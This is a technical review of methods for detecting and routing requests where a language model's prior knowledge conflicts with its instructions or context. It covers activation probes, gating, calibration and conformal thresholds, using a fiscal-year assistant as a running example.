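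It is less certain that the written reasoning drives the answer. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that no conflict existed and the model would trust the context, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. Three Claude models gained two to five points from the five steps, but the same sentence hardly affected them. A router that uses the verdict in step 3 as its conflict score would therefore have to check, for each model, that the verdict is related to the model's subsequent behavior.

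### Routing only the flagged cases

The procedure helps with altered documents but hurts with clean ones, so it is a natural candidate for routing. Chen and colleagues' routing variant comes closest to a direct test of routing by an output-based conflict score. Its gate gives Gemini the document and the model's own answer, and Gemini estimates the probability that the two explicitly contradict each other. If that probability is above 0.7, the request goes through the five steps. Otherwise it gets the ordinary prompt.

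The gate sent 30% of the altered records to the longer procedure, and overall accuracy was 68.5%. Sending a random 30% would give an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 63.0 + 0.3 × 78.1, or 67.5%. The gate's advantage is about 22 answers out of 2,250, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose the threshold by looking at 100 records from the same pool, which may have inflated the result.

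This gate gained 5.5 points, compared with 4.5 for picking records at random. A better gate could have gained much more. The five steps have a net gain of 15.1 points, so they fix at least 15.1% of the records, and a gate that picked the right 30% would have reached at least 78.1%.

But the test was harder than routing would be in practice. Every record contained an alteration, so the test could only show whether the gate picked the cases that *benefit* from the procedure, not whether it could tell conflict from no conflict. Most of the gate's value would come from that second distinction, because the procedure lowers the score by 17.7 points on clean documents. If the gate had flagged the same 30% of altered documents and no clean ones, it would have scored 76.7% on an even mix of the two, against 74.0% for the ordinary prompt, but nobody has shown that it would leave clean documents alone.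 It also flagged fewer than a third of the altered records, although a manual check of 200 found a genuine conflict in 92%. One possible reason is the drift in step 2. If the model's "own" answer has already moved towards the document, the gate detects no conflict.

Unlike in the fiscal-year case, following the context was the error in this test, and steps 4 and 5 instruct the model to favor established fact. If a company starts its fiscal year in April, those steps might well lead the model to change the first quarter back to January through March. The first three steps would still work for that company's assistant, but the last two would need a rule about who has authority over what.

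### Other tests of gates

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, tested a trained gate on a mixture of records with and without conflict. The gate uses the model's attention, an internal signal of which words the model is drawing on, to choose between ordinary decoding and a contrastive method that favours the context. With Llama2-7B, ordinary decoding scored 66.0%, a random gate 71.5%, the contrastive method applied to every record 78.6%, and the trained gate 81.1%.

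This looks like a much better result for routing, but detecting conflict can't by itself explain the 81.1%. The contrastive method also raised accuracy on records without conflict, from 78.1% to 83.2%. A gate that separated the two kinds of record perfectly would send those without conflict to ordinary decoding and score about 76.0% overall, which is worse than having no gate. Either the gate's mistakes happen to fall on records that benefit from them, or something else differed between the runs.

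A more recent study of memory in AI agents, *Route to Remember* (2026), used only outputs and found little benefit. It routed on how well five sampled answers agreed. On questions at the edge of what the agent's memory covered, accuracy rose with agreement to 97% when agreement was nearly perfect, then fell to 40% when it was perfect. A wrong value, such as a middle name copied from the surname, repeats exactly, while admissions of ignorance vary in wording. Routing on agreement raised accuracy by one point with fresh memories but lowered it overall once older ones were included. The researchers switched to checking the finished answer against the stored notes, which are again a separate estimate of what the answer should be. That estimate has to be current, though, and merging outdated entries in the store cut false verdicts of conflict from 36% to 1%.

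### What the comparison costs

All of these detectors run a model before routing the request, so they lose part of the saving a router is meant to provide.

| Method | Work per request |
|---|---|
| One answer with the instruction, one without | 2 calls, plus 1 to estimate what the instruction implies |
| Five-step prompt (Chen and colleagues) | 1 long call, equal to about 3 ordinary ones |
| Gate, with five steps for 30% of requests | 1.6 ordinary calls as reported, up to 3.6 with the gate's own |
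| Notes on the model's knowledge (Pham Van and Tran) | At least 8 calls, taking 5.2 to 6.3 seconds |
| Separate judgement of each answer (Zhu and colleagues) | For K samples per side, 2K answers and 2K evaluations, plus 1 pass over the question |
| Attention gate (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.96 seconds, against 0.50 for a simple contrastive method |

The reported 1.6 is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3. This leaves out two calls that every request needs, one to produce the model's own answer and one to score the contradiction. Counting each as 1 brings the total to 3.6. That is an upper limit because both outputs are short, but at that limit the gate takes more compute than running the five steps on every request.

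Computing the divergence requires the model's probabilities, but many commercial services return only text. The system can estimate the probabilities by sampling, but ten samples on each side take 20 calls, and the estimate for a true probability of 0.3 could still fall anywhere from about 0.0 to 0.6. The system must also decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. A real system prompt may contain twenty instructions, and to find which of them conflicts with the prior, the system would have to remove them one at a time, making 21 calls per request.

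The system can avoid most of this extra computation for a standing instruction like the fiscal calendar. The operator already knows that Q1 means April to June, so the system can have the assistant answer once and check which months the answer used.

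## Predicting failure from activations and from the model's own report

When nobody has written down the answer an instruction implies, the system needs another way to predict failure. One option is to use the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a request, which determine what it will write. If these numbers differ when the model is about to follow its prior instead of the instruction, a small classifier can detect the difference before the model writes the first word of its answer. A simpler option is to ask the model how confident it is that it will follow the instruction.

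### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one list of numbers, a vector, for every token, and the next layer adds its own contribution to that vector. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these vectors, and a linear probe is the simplest kind. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

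P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation vector, w is the weight vector, b is a constant that some versions leave out, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. If x is (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), w is (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b is zero, then w·x + b = 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82.

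Researchers train the probe on vectors with known labels, adjusting its weights until it gives the right labels high probability. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small dataset by accident, so researchers usually penalise large weights and test the probe on examples it has not seen. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that neuroscientists train similar classifiers on brain scans, where each reading averages hundreds of thousands of neurons. In a language model, by contrast, researchers can read every activation exactly.

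A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information in a simple form. It doesn't show that the model uses that information.

### Presence and outcome

A probe learns whatever separates its labels, and studies of conflict use two kinds of label. *Presence* labels record whether a request contains a conflict, and *outcome* labels record whether the model follows its prior instead of the instruction when the two conflict.

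For the fiscal-year assistant, an operator could get presence labels by running the same questions under two system prompts, one in which the year starts in April and one in which it starts in January. The operator would know these labels in advance. Outcome labels would come from the April prompts alone, and the operator would have to let the assistant answer each question and check which months it used. This takes more work, and a model that rarely fails provides few examples of failure to learn from. A router still needs outcome labels unless the model follows its prior instead of the instruction so often that presence labels are a fair substitute.

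Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained probes for both. They first recorded how Llama3-8B answered factual questions without a document, then paired each question with one document that supported the model's answer and another that contradicted it. They trained a separate probe for each layer on the vector at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first token of its answer from that position. No question appeared in both the training data and the test data.

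The presence probes performed at chance in the early layers, began to improve around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% accuracy around layer 14 of 32. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern on three datasets. A system could therefore compute the score with a single pass through less than half of the network, before the model writes anything.

The outcome probes kept improving until layer 16 or 17. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model selects which source to use after it detects the conflict. That order is plausible, but the probes show only the layers at which each kind of information becomes easy to read. Without using a trained probe, Zhao and colleagues also found that from about layer 20 to layer 30, the vectors were more skewed, with more of their total size in a few entries, when the model was going to follow the document rather than its prior. The overall size of the vectors hardly differed.

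The difference between detecting a conflict and predicting that the prior will win matters in practice. A follow-up paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024), confirmed on held-out data that the signal of a conflict's presence also grows towards the middle layers in Gemma2-9B. Without intervention, Llama3-8B kept to its prior in about 27% of the conflicts in NQSwap, the main dataset in both papers. Even a perfect conflict detector would therefore flag nearly four requests for each one in which the prior won.

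The 90% may also overstate the probe's accuracy outside NQSwap. The contradicting documents in NQSwap are ordinary passages with the answer swapped for another name, which may fit its surroundings badly. The probe could get part of its accuracy from detecting this poor fit, which is absent from a company's sentence about its April calendar.

### From questions to code

A router will encounter kinds of conflict that are missing from a probe's training data, so a probe is much more useful if it works on those too. To test this, Bae and colleagues trained probes on two sets of questions, about capitals and Olympic medallists, and on a set of Python tasks in which the prompt says that a function or operator no longer exists. They describe the probes as predicting which source the answer relies on. However, they count the prompts in their datasets as conflicting or true, which suggests that the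 labels recorded whether a conflict was present.

Within each domain, the probes' accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 99.4% for questions and 100% for code. The makeup of the prompts makes these figures less impressive. About two-thirds of the question prompts contained a conflict, so a probe that always predicted "conflict" would be right 67% of the time, which is about the accuracy the probes reached at the lowest layer. The conflicting code prompts also include a statement that something "has been deprecated", and a probe could score 100% by detecting that statement.

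They then applied the question-trained probes to the code prompts, half of which contained a conflict.

| Layer (8B model) | Accuracy on questions | Accuracy on code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| 18 | 96.7% | 56.5% |
| 19 | 97.3% | 63.1% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 80.7% |
| 21 | 97.7% | 72.7% |
| 22 | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| 31 | 99.4% | 50.0% |

The claim that large models have some general representation of conflict is based on the best result, 80.7% at layer 20. But an operator could not have chosen that layer without labelled code prompts. Going by accuracy on questions, the operator would have picked layer 31, where the probe was useless on code. The result also depended on the type of probe, since a non-linear probe scored 50.0% at layer 20. In the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy at one layer fell to 28.4%, which means the pattern the probe had learned usually gave the wrong answer.

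The probes behind the 50.0% figures may still carry some signal. At many layers the accuracy was exactly 50.00% in all five repetitions, as happens when a probe gives every prompt the same label. The change of domain may have pushed all the scores to one side of the threshold while leaving conflict prompts ranked somewhat above the others. In that case, a new threshold set with a few labelled examples would recover part of the signal. Bae and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

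The researchers also tried to change which source the model used by shifting its activations along the direction a probe had learned. If this direction controlled the choice, the shift should often have switched the source. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it switched the source in only 2% to 14% of attempts within a domain. The probes probably detect something that accompanies the conflict but has little influence on how the model resolves it.

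### Conflict that emerges during reasoning

A conflict in a prompt may never affect the answer, or may start to matter only halfway through a long chain of reasoning. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish objective conflicts from effective ones. An *objective conflict* is a contradiction between the sources available to the model (in their study, an image, a text and the model's prior). An *effective conflict* is a point in the reasoning where the model relies on incompatible facts.

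The researchers built prompts with exactly one objective conflict each, collected about 7,500 chains of reasoning from three models that handle both images and text, and used a language model to mark the passages where a conflict became active. Conflicts became active in 78% to 90% of the chains, depending on the model. The researchers then trained probes to classify each token during generation as free of conflict or as one of three conflict types. For conflicts between the text and the prior, the type closest to the fiscal-year case, linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.984 to 0.986.

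Those figures come from scoring each marked passage by its highest-scoring token, which requires knowing where the passage begins and ends. A live monitor has to score tokens one at a time, without those boundaries. When scored on individual tokens, the probe missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. If 5% of tokens involve a conflict, which is typical of these chains, 1,000 tokens would produce about 27 correct flags and 107 false ones. A monitor would therefore have to combine evidence over many tokens before interrupting the model. Counting flags over a whole chain helped Tang and colleagues identify which type of conflict the prompt contained, and in two of the models they identified the text-prior type every time.

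A probe of this kind can't choose which model to start with, but it suits a cascade that can stop a model partway through its reasoning. A cheaper alternative could be to have another language model look for the same conflicts in the text, without access to activations, since a language model produced the probe's labels by reading the finished text.

### Will the model follow the instruction?

The outcome of a conflict is usually harder to predict than its presence, though results vary a lot with how uniform the requests are. One strong result concerns the instruction hierarchy, the rule that some instructions, such as an operator's, outrank others, such as a user's. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt, using 5,000 examples split evenly between the two classes. The best probe reached 0.97. Surface features of the prompts alone reached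 about 0.80, and the paper argues that a probe's score should be compared with that figure rather than with chance. By that comparison, the activations added about 17 points. The conflict here is between two instructions, which is related to conflict with a prior but not the same.

Scores are much lower with more varied instructions. In two 2025 papers, Heo and colleagues asked whether models "know" internally when they follow instructions and whether they estimate their own uncertainty about it well. Dong, Zhang and colleagues took up both questions in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) and required the prediction to come before the answer. They expanded IFEval into IFEval++, which gives each of 541 prompts nine close variants. Small changes had large effects, as in a pilot with Qwen3-8B where raising a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most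 610" made the model fail many prompts it had passed.

For each of two models, they compared three ways of distinguishing 600 prompts that the model followed from 600 that it did not. The first was the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 9, that it would follow the prompt. The second was the prompt's *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable its wording is under the model. The third was a linear probe on the final token of the prompt, trained on 400 other prompts. The table gives the AUROC of each.

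| Signal | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Prompt perplexity | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Linear probe | 0.757 | 0.759 |

The probe is clearly the best of the three, but Dong and colleagues call it far from reliable. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests would fail and that the probe's scores follow a bell curve of the same width for failures and successes. With an AUROC of 0.757, a threshold that flags a tenth of the requests that would succeed would catch about 8 of the 20 failures and raise 98 false alarms. This estimate may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers selected the best layer using the same 1,200 prompts on which they report its score.

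Also, not all of these failures are conflicts with a prior. IFEval++ checks requirements such as word counts and file formats. A model that writes 640 words when told to stay under 600 may be following a habit of long answers, or it may be bad at counting words.

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict wrong answers to ordinary questions, again before the model had written anything. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 for models trained to follow instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.63 for Llama base models, which lack that training. For the instruction-trained models, waiting for the first token of the answer raised AUROC by only 0.005 on average, so a router loses almost nothing by reading the activations before the answer begins.

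The study also shows that failures are much easier to detect when the correct answer is available. On multiple-choice questions, the probability that the instruction-trained models gave to the correct option separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.974 to 0.999. This measure can't be used without the correct answer. When that answer is available, as with the fiscal calendar, checking the model's answer against it will probably work better than using a probe.

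Yeom and colleagues' main finding is that in 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from instruction-trained models, the model had given a probability of at least 0.2 to a first token of the correct answer. This share rose with model size. In about four-fifths of these cases, the model started with a token of the correct answer but then continued differently, as in "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model was close to "Smith". The cases where the model chose a different first token are clearer evidence that it nearly answered correctly, and they make up 3% to 10% of all errors.

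### What the model says about its own confidence

Stated confidence can be collected from any model, including those available only through a commercial service, but on IFEval++ it was almost no help in predicting failure. Overconfidence alone can't explain this result, although Dong and colleagues give it as the cause. If every score were two points too high, the requests would stay in the same order and the AUROC wouldn't change.

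Stated confidence did no better on Wu and Xiao's redefined words, where its AUROC was 0.46 when the prompt lacked the definition. Asking the model whether the request uses any term in an unusual sense might work better than asking whether it will comply, since the answer is in the text. But even a correct answer would not show whether the model will comply.

Token probabilities may become less useful for predicting failure as models grow. In Yeom and colleagues' clearer cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-trained Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. In base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Instruction training seems to make larger models assign higher probabilities to their answers, whether right or wrong, so a high probability is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

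### Difficulty and other shortcuts

A probe may score well by learning a feature of the dataset that happens to go with the label, such as the length or format of the prompt. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes this problem in its title. Simple baselines help expose it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts a model's success from its activations before it answers, includes a baseline that uses only the number of words in the prompt. It also tries many layers and positions but runs only the selected probe on the test data, and only once, which avoids picking the best layer after seeing the test results.

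Failure predictors can also rely on task difficulty, a shortcut that is harder to remove. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one, without using any information about what the agent does. The 20 attempts form 100 pairs of a failure and a success. The predictor ranks 81 of them correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50.

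The same thing happens in large datasets. On 80,036 attempts, a predictor that used only how often the same model failed its other attempts at the task reached an AUROC of 0.945. Monitors based on the early steps of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task. Probes on the activations of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, were also weak early in a run. Stopping runs early saved enough computation to be worthwhile only when a monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

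This criticism applies more to monitors that interrupt a run than to routers. A probe that reads only the prompt gives every repeat of that prompt the same score, so it cannot distinguish between attempts. It can only estimate how often a request fails, which is what a router needs to choose a model.

The cause of the failure still matters for where the request should go. A more capable model should help with a long proof, but a redefined term may need a person who knows the company's calendar. A probe trained on a mixture of requests could give both the same high score. IFEval++ carries this risk because close variants of the same prompt may have appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe could partly recognise which prompts are hard. Training the probe only on items that the model can solve under the normal instruction, as in Farajidizaji and Raina's rule, would remove most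 of the problem.

### Models that give no warning

Some models may have no internal signal to detect. In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) looked for sudden changes in the activations before a model settled on a wrong answer. Two of the three testable models showed none, while the third, Phi-3-mini, showed a spike 57 tokens before it settled.

The evidence is very thin. The 57 tokens come from a single run on a single arithmetic problem. When Ruddell ran the problem 50 times with some randomness in word choice, the spike appeared in only 17 runs. The matching 50 runs for Mistral, one of the two silent models, used its base version instead of the instruction-trained one. Ruddell concludes that pretraining determines whether a model gives a warning, but the Phi-3 he compared with the base Mistral was instruction-trained. Yeom and colleagues found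 that instruction training changes how much a probe can detect, so it might account for part of the difference. Ruddell also works for a company in this field and has not published the formula for the measure.

Phi-3's spike appeared when the model followed a definition in the prompt against its prior, a point Ruddell doesn't discuss. The test problem is to start with 8, double it, subtract 4 and multiply by the number of steps so far. The usual answer is 36, but the prompt defines a step so that reading the problem counts as one, which makes the answer 48. Ruddell counts 48 as an error. In the fiscal-year assistant, the same spike would accompany the correct answer, April to June. Like the divergence between two answers, it would signal conflicts in which the model follows the instruction. The experiment doesn't show what happens inside a model when it follows its prior instead.

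### Access to the model

A probe adds almost no computation if the model is going to read the prompt anyway. Zhu and colleagues' method also uses activations, but it lacks this advantage because it needs several sampled answers first. The main obstacle is getting access to the activations, which requires the model's weights or a provider willing to run the probe. Most of the strongest models are available only as services that return text.

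An operator could instead run a small open model in front of a closed one and probe the small model's activations. This might detect whether an instruction conflicts with the closed model's priors, since two models often share conventions such as the usual meaning of Q1. It is much less promising for predicting whether the closed model will follow the instruction, because models differ widely in which instructions they fail to follow.

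The evidence on conflict itself also comes from small and fairly old models. Zhao and colleagues, Bae and colleagues, Tang and colleagues and *How Language Models Choose Sides* all used open models with at most 11 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. The tests on newer models, such as Qwen3.6, were about predicting failure in general, not conflict. Among these experiments, only Bae and colleagues' move from questions to code tested a probe on a kind of conflict it had not been trained on, and none tested a convention or a habit. Anyone building a probe for the fiscal-year assistant would have to train it on that assistant's own requests. Dong and colleagues needed only 400 labelled prompts to reach an AUROC of about 0.76, but half of those prompts were failures. An assistant that fails on 2% of its requests would have to answer about 10,000 to produce 200 failures.

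## Turning detector scores into probabilities that can be trusted

A detector with a good AUROC ranks requests well, but a router also needs probabilities, because whether to defer a request depends on how likely it is to go wrong. If deferral is worthwhile only above a 10% risk, setting the router's threshold requires finding the score that corresponds to that risk. A detector is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the requests with a predicted risk of 0.3 go wrong.

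The invented figures below describe a detector for the fiscal-year assistant. It scored 1,000 requests, and the prior wrongly won on 20 of them.

| Stated risk | Requests | Went wrong | Observed risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 6 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The detector ranks requests well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its probabilities are far too high. A router with a 10% cut-off would defer 200 requests, although only the 50 in the bottom row have an actual risk above 10%.

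*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated and observed risk, weighted by the number of requests in each group. Here it is 0.8 × 0.045 + 0.15 × 0.26 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.105. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. This detector's Brier score is 0.048. Replacing each stated risk with the observed risk in its group would lower the score to 0.018 and leave the AUROC unchanged.

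A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful. A detector that gave every one of these requests a risk of 0.02 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.020, but a router couldn't use it to tell requests apart. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly this problem. It studies questions about officeholders where a model has learned both the old and the new name but prefers the old one unless the question includes a date. This conflict is within the prior, not between the prior and an instruction, but the probes were tested at a realistic rate of 2% to 7% positive cases. ECE was below 0.02 on all four models, while AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66.

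On Mistral-7B, a threshold of 0.15 flagged 146 questions, 16 of which were real conflicts, and missed another 55 conflicts. The probe's Brier score was 0.053. Predicting the calibration data's conflict rate for every question would have scored about 0.051, so the probe's predictions added almost nothing useful beyond that rate.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Two standard methods turn scores into calibrated probabilities. Both need labelled requests held out from the detector's training, because the detector's scores on its training data tend to be too extreme.

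*Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999, fits an S-shaped curve, p = σ(As + B), where s is the score and σ is the sigmoid function:

1. Score the labelled requests.
2. Find the values of A and B that make the observed outcomes most probable.
3. Put every new score through the formula.

If the fit gives A = 6 and B = −7, a score of 0.9 becomes σ(−1.6), or 17%, and a score of 0.5 becomes σ(−4), or 2%. The method estimates only two numbers, so it can work with fairly little data, but it fits badly if the true relationship isn't sigmoid.

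*Isotonic regression* assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises:

1. Sort the labelled requests by score, and write 1 for each failure and 0 for each success.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, replace both with their average.
3. Repeat, averaging whole groups where necessary, until the values never fall.

The eight requests to the finance assistant in the first section have the outcomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 when sorted from lowest to highest score. Averaging the fourth with the fifth and the sixth with the seventh gives 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1. Any new request that scores 0.9 or more would then get a risk of 100% based on a single example. The method is flexible but needs plenty of positive cases. Hossain and colleagues had only 19 for calibrating their smallest model, and they warn that the fit is unstable.

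Neither method can fix a poor ranking. Platt scaling preserves the order of requests as long as A is positive, and isotonic regression can only add ties. A better ranking requires a better score. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes one for language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. On a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.217 and an AUROC of 0.642. Prompting the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the results lowered ECE to 0.095 and raised AUROC to 0.723.

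### Rare conflicts and balanced benchmarks

Suppose 2% of 100,000 requests contain a conflict, and a detector catches 80% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 10% of everything else. Of its 11,400 flags, 1,600 (14%) are real conflicts and 9,800 are false alarms.

Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of requests with and without conflict. On such a benchmark, the same detector would flag 80 of every 100 conflicts and 10 of every 100 other requests, so 89% of its flags would be real. An operator who calibrated the detector on this benchmark would give each flag an 89% probability of being real, more than six times the true figure in live traffic. Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot remove this error, because they fit probabilities to the conflict rate in the calibration data.

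The correction is an application of Bayes' rule. Pham Van and Tran use it to adjust the probability that an answer taken from a document is right, but it works for conflict too:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀, where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)]

P is the stated probability, P′ is the corrected probability, π₀ is the share of conflicts in the calibration data and π is their share in live traffic. The correction is easier to follow in odds. On the benchmark, the odds of a conflict are 1 to 1 before detection and 8 to 1 after a flag. In live traffic, the odds before detection are only 1 to 49, so the odds that a flag is real are 8 times 1/49, or 0.163, which corresponds to a probability of 14%.

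The operator has to know what share of live requests contain a conflict, which is hard to measure when conflicts are rare. If a random sample of 500 requests contains ten conflicts, the true share could plausibly be between 1.1% and 3.6%. The corrected probability that a flagged request contains a conflict would then range from 8% to 23%.

The formula also assumes that live conflicts get the same range of scores as benchmark conflicts and that only their share differs. On Pham Van and Tran's own benchmark, calibration error was lowest when they entered the true share, at 0.029 for Qwen3.5-35B and 0.054 for Llama-3.1-8B. On ClashEval, an outside test with different kinds of documents, the true share again gave the lowest error, but it was still high. At their preregistered setting, the system gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. A benchmark built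 by swapping names in documents, such as NQSwap, probably has the same weakness.

### Conformal thresholds

*Conformal prediction* uses a labelled calibration set to choose a threshold that controls an error rate, however good or bad the scores are. Suppose the operator has collected 99 requests on which the assistant wrongly followed its prior and wants to catch at least 90% of such failures. The operator sorts their detector scores and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest. If the next failure comes from the same kind of traffic, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the other 99, so there is a 10 in 100 chance that it lands below the threshold and the router misses it.

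This 90% is an average over similar traffic and may not hold for particular kinds of request. The router could catch every failure that mentions "Q1", miss every one that mentions "the first three months", and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. A detector that guesses at random would satisfy it by flagging about 90% of all requests.

*Conformal risk control* extends the idea to other kinds of loss. Let the loss be 1 when the router keeps a request that goes wrong and 0 otherwise. The operator may raise the threshold, which keeps more requests, as long as (kept failures + 1) / (n + 1) stays at or below the limit, where n is the number of calibration requests. With 500 calibration requests and a limit of 5%, at most 24 of the kept requests may fail.

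*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applied this approach to a commercial router. The system chooses among four models, from a small classifier to GPT-4-Turbo, and passes a request up to the next model if the answer's average token probability falls below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold for each task and model from 500 labelled examples, and aimed for the router to accept an inadequate answer on no more than 5% of requests. In an eight-week pilot on about 5,000 customer-service queries a day, the system cut costs by 58% compared with always using the largest model.

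However, the formula they give controls a different error. It sets the threshold at about the 95th percentile of uncertainty among the *adequate* answers, which limits needless escalation to about 5% of those answers. Suppose 400 of the 500 answers are adequate and 100 are not. If the uncertainty scores don't separate the two groups at all, the router will keep about 95 of the 100 inadequate answers, or 19% of all requests. The rate Guo and colleagues measured was 4.2% on their benchmark and 4.8% in the pilot, so the router met its target. But it did so because the models and uncertainty scores were good enough on that traffic, and the formula would not have prevented a much worse result.

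### Allowing for an unlucky sample

A threshold that works on a few hundred calibration requests may do so partly by luck. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, show what can happen without a margin for this. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict, before the model wrote anything, the answer it would reach after step-by-step reasoning. When a probe was confident enough, the system returned the predicted answer and skipped the reasoning. Across 27 classification datasets, this saved 65% of the computation on average, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.4 points on any dataset.

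They also used probes to predict whether the model would break a required format, which is closer to what a router needs. They present the confident predictions as provably reliable, but they chose the lowest threshold at which 90% of predictions on a validation set were right, which will be too low if that set happens to be easy. When the required format was a JSON object with set fields, the accuracy of confident predictions on new requests fell as low as 84%, and on one of the three datasets the probe was never confident enough to make a prediction. Predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question *wrong* was close to guessing, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

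Jung and colleagues add the missing margin. Their method starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts how often the judge disagreed with people among the cases above the threshold, and calculates the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with that count. It stops before this upper bound passes the limit. If the limit is 10% and the method allows a one-in-ten chance that the bound is too low, 5 errors in 100 cases are acceptable because they give a bound of about 9.1%. Six errors raise the bound to about 10.3%, which is over the limit, whereas a method without the margin would accept as many as nine.

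They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times with different calibration sets. The table compares three ways of setting the threshold. "Answered" is the share of cases that the system judged instead of abstaining.

| Method | Summaries, 90% target: runs that met it | Answered | Chatbot answers, 85% target: runs that met it | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, stated confidence taken at face value | 42.0% | 89.6% | 0.1% | 95.2% |
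| GPT-4-turbo, no margin | 47.5% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Upper bound, with three judges in a cascade | 90.8% | 55.7% | 91.0% | 63.2% |

Without the margin, an operator had about an even chance of getting a threshold that missed the target. The margin reduced that chance to about one in ten, as designed, and the system still answered about as many cases.

The margin must be larger when the calibration set is small. Hou, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*, used only 100 cases. Their cascade answers technical questions with a small model, a larger one or a human expert, and they wanted 95% confidence that no more than 30% of the final answers would disagree with the expert's. Choosing the cheapest thresholds that met the limit on the calibration cases did not meet this requirement, but their statistical method did.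 By their formula, the method accepts a pair of thresholds only if the pair produces at most 14 errors in the 100 cases, less than half of the 30 that the limit allows.

With 100 cases, their formula could not guarantee a limit of 5%, even if none of the cases went wrong. It would need more than 900 error-free cases, while the exact calculation that Jung and colleagues use would need only about 90. When no thresholds pass, the system sends everything to the expert, whose answers count as correct by definition. Poor scores therefore can't break the guarantee, but they can make the system useless by leaving every case to the expert.

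The savings that Hou and colleagues report are less convincing than the guarantee. They set the cost of an expert's answer at 10 units and the larger model's at 7, although their analysis assumes that people cost far more than models. In the version that prompts each model ten times to estimate its uncertainty, the larger model costs 70 units, which makes it more expensive than the expert.

### New instructions and updated models

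All of these guarantees assume that future requests resemble the calibration set. Hou and colleagues show how to relax this assumption by subtracting the *total variation distance* between the old and new traffic from the error limit. This distance is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of cases. If 3% of the new traffic is a new kind of request, the distance is at least 0.03, and a 5% limit shrinks to at most 2%. If new kinds make up 5% of traffic, no error is allowed on the old ones. A company that introduces a new convention could easily reach that level within a week, and the operator would have to notice that the traffic had changed before adjusting the limit.

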